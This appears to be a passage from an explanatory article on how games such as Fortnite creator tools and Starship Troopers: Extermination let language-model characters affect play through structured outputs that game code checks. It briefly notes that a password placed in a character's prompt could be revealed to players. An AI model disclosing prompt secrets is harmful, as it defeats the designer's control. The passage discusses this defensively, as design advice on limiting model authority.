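The newer system also allows characters to affect the game. In an example from Epic's April announcement, a player who wants to enter a tournament has to reach a certain level and persuade a character that they are worthy, and then the city gates open. Epic Games' *Drive Gameplay with Structured Output in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* explains the mechanism. For the gate, it could work like this:

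1. The creator defines a field called "Convinced", which can only be true or false, and describes in words when the model should set it to true.
2. The creator registers an action that uses this field and writes a function to receive the result.
3. The player argues with the gatekeeper. The model writes a spoken reply and fills in the field.
4. The function reads the value, looks up the player's level, and opens the gate only if both conditions hold.

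The model can't open the gate, because the code checks the player's level. A level 3 player who persuades the gatekeeper stays outside if the gate requires level 10. The model can still be wrong about whether the player was convincing, so the creator should let it decide only matters where the story works with either outcome.

Developers can easily give the model more responsibility than it needs. Epic's sample code has the model output how many times it has spoken to the player, but the program already receives a signal every time the character speaks, so it could count those signals without error. Epic Games' *Create a Persona in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* suggests locking part of a game behind a secret password and having the model judge whether the player knows it. The password would then presumably be in the model's prompt, so the character could reveal it.

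This division of labour is also common in research. In 15 of the 42 papers in Mian and colleagues' survey, the model produces both speech and commands, and the game engine carries out the commands. In the talk *Brains on the Battlefield* (AI and Games Conference, 2026), Murali Mantravadi of the chip company Qualcomm applies it to the commercial shooting game *Starship Troopers: Extermination*. Players give spoken orders to computer-controlled teammates. A language model turns each order into a plan with dialogue and actions for the squad, while the game's existing systems handle movement and other basic mechanics. If the plan sends a soldier through a wall, the movement system can block that move.

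The protection depends on how tightly the model's output is limited. A true-or-false field has two possible values, and a creator can plan for both. Epic's system also allows free-text fields, which the game can show to players on a billboard or in a pop-up window. This text needs the same checks as speech, because the code doesn't control what the model writes.
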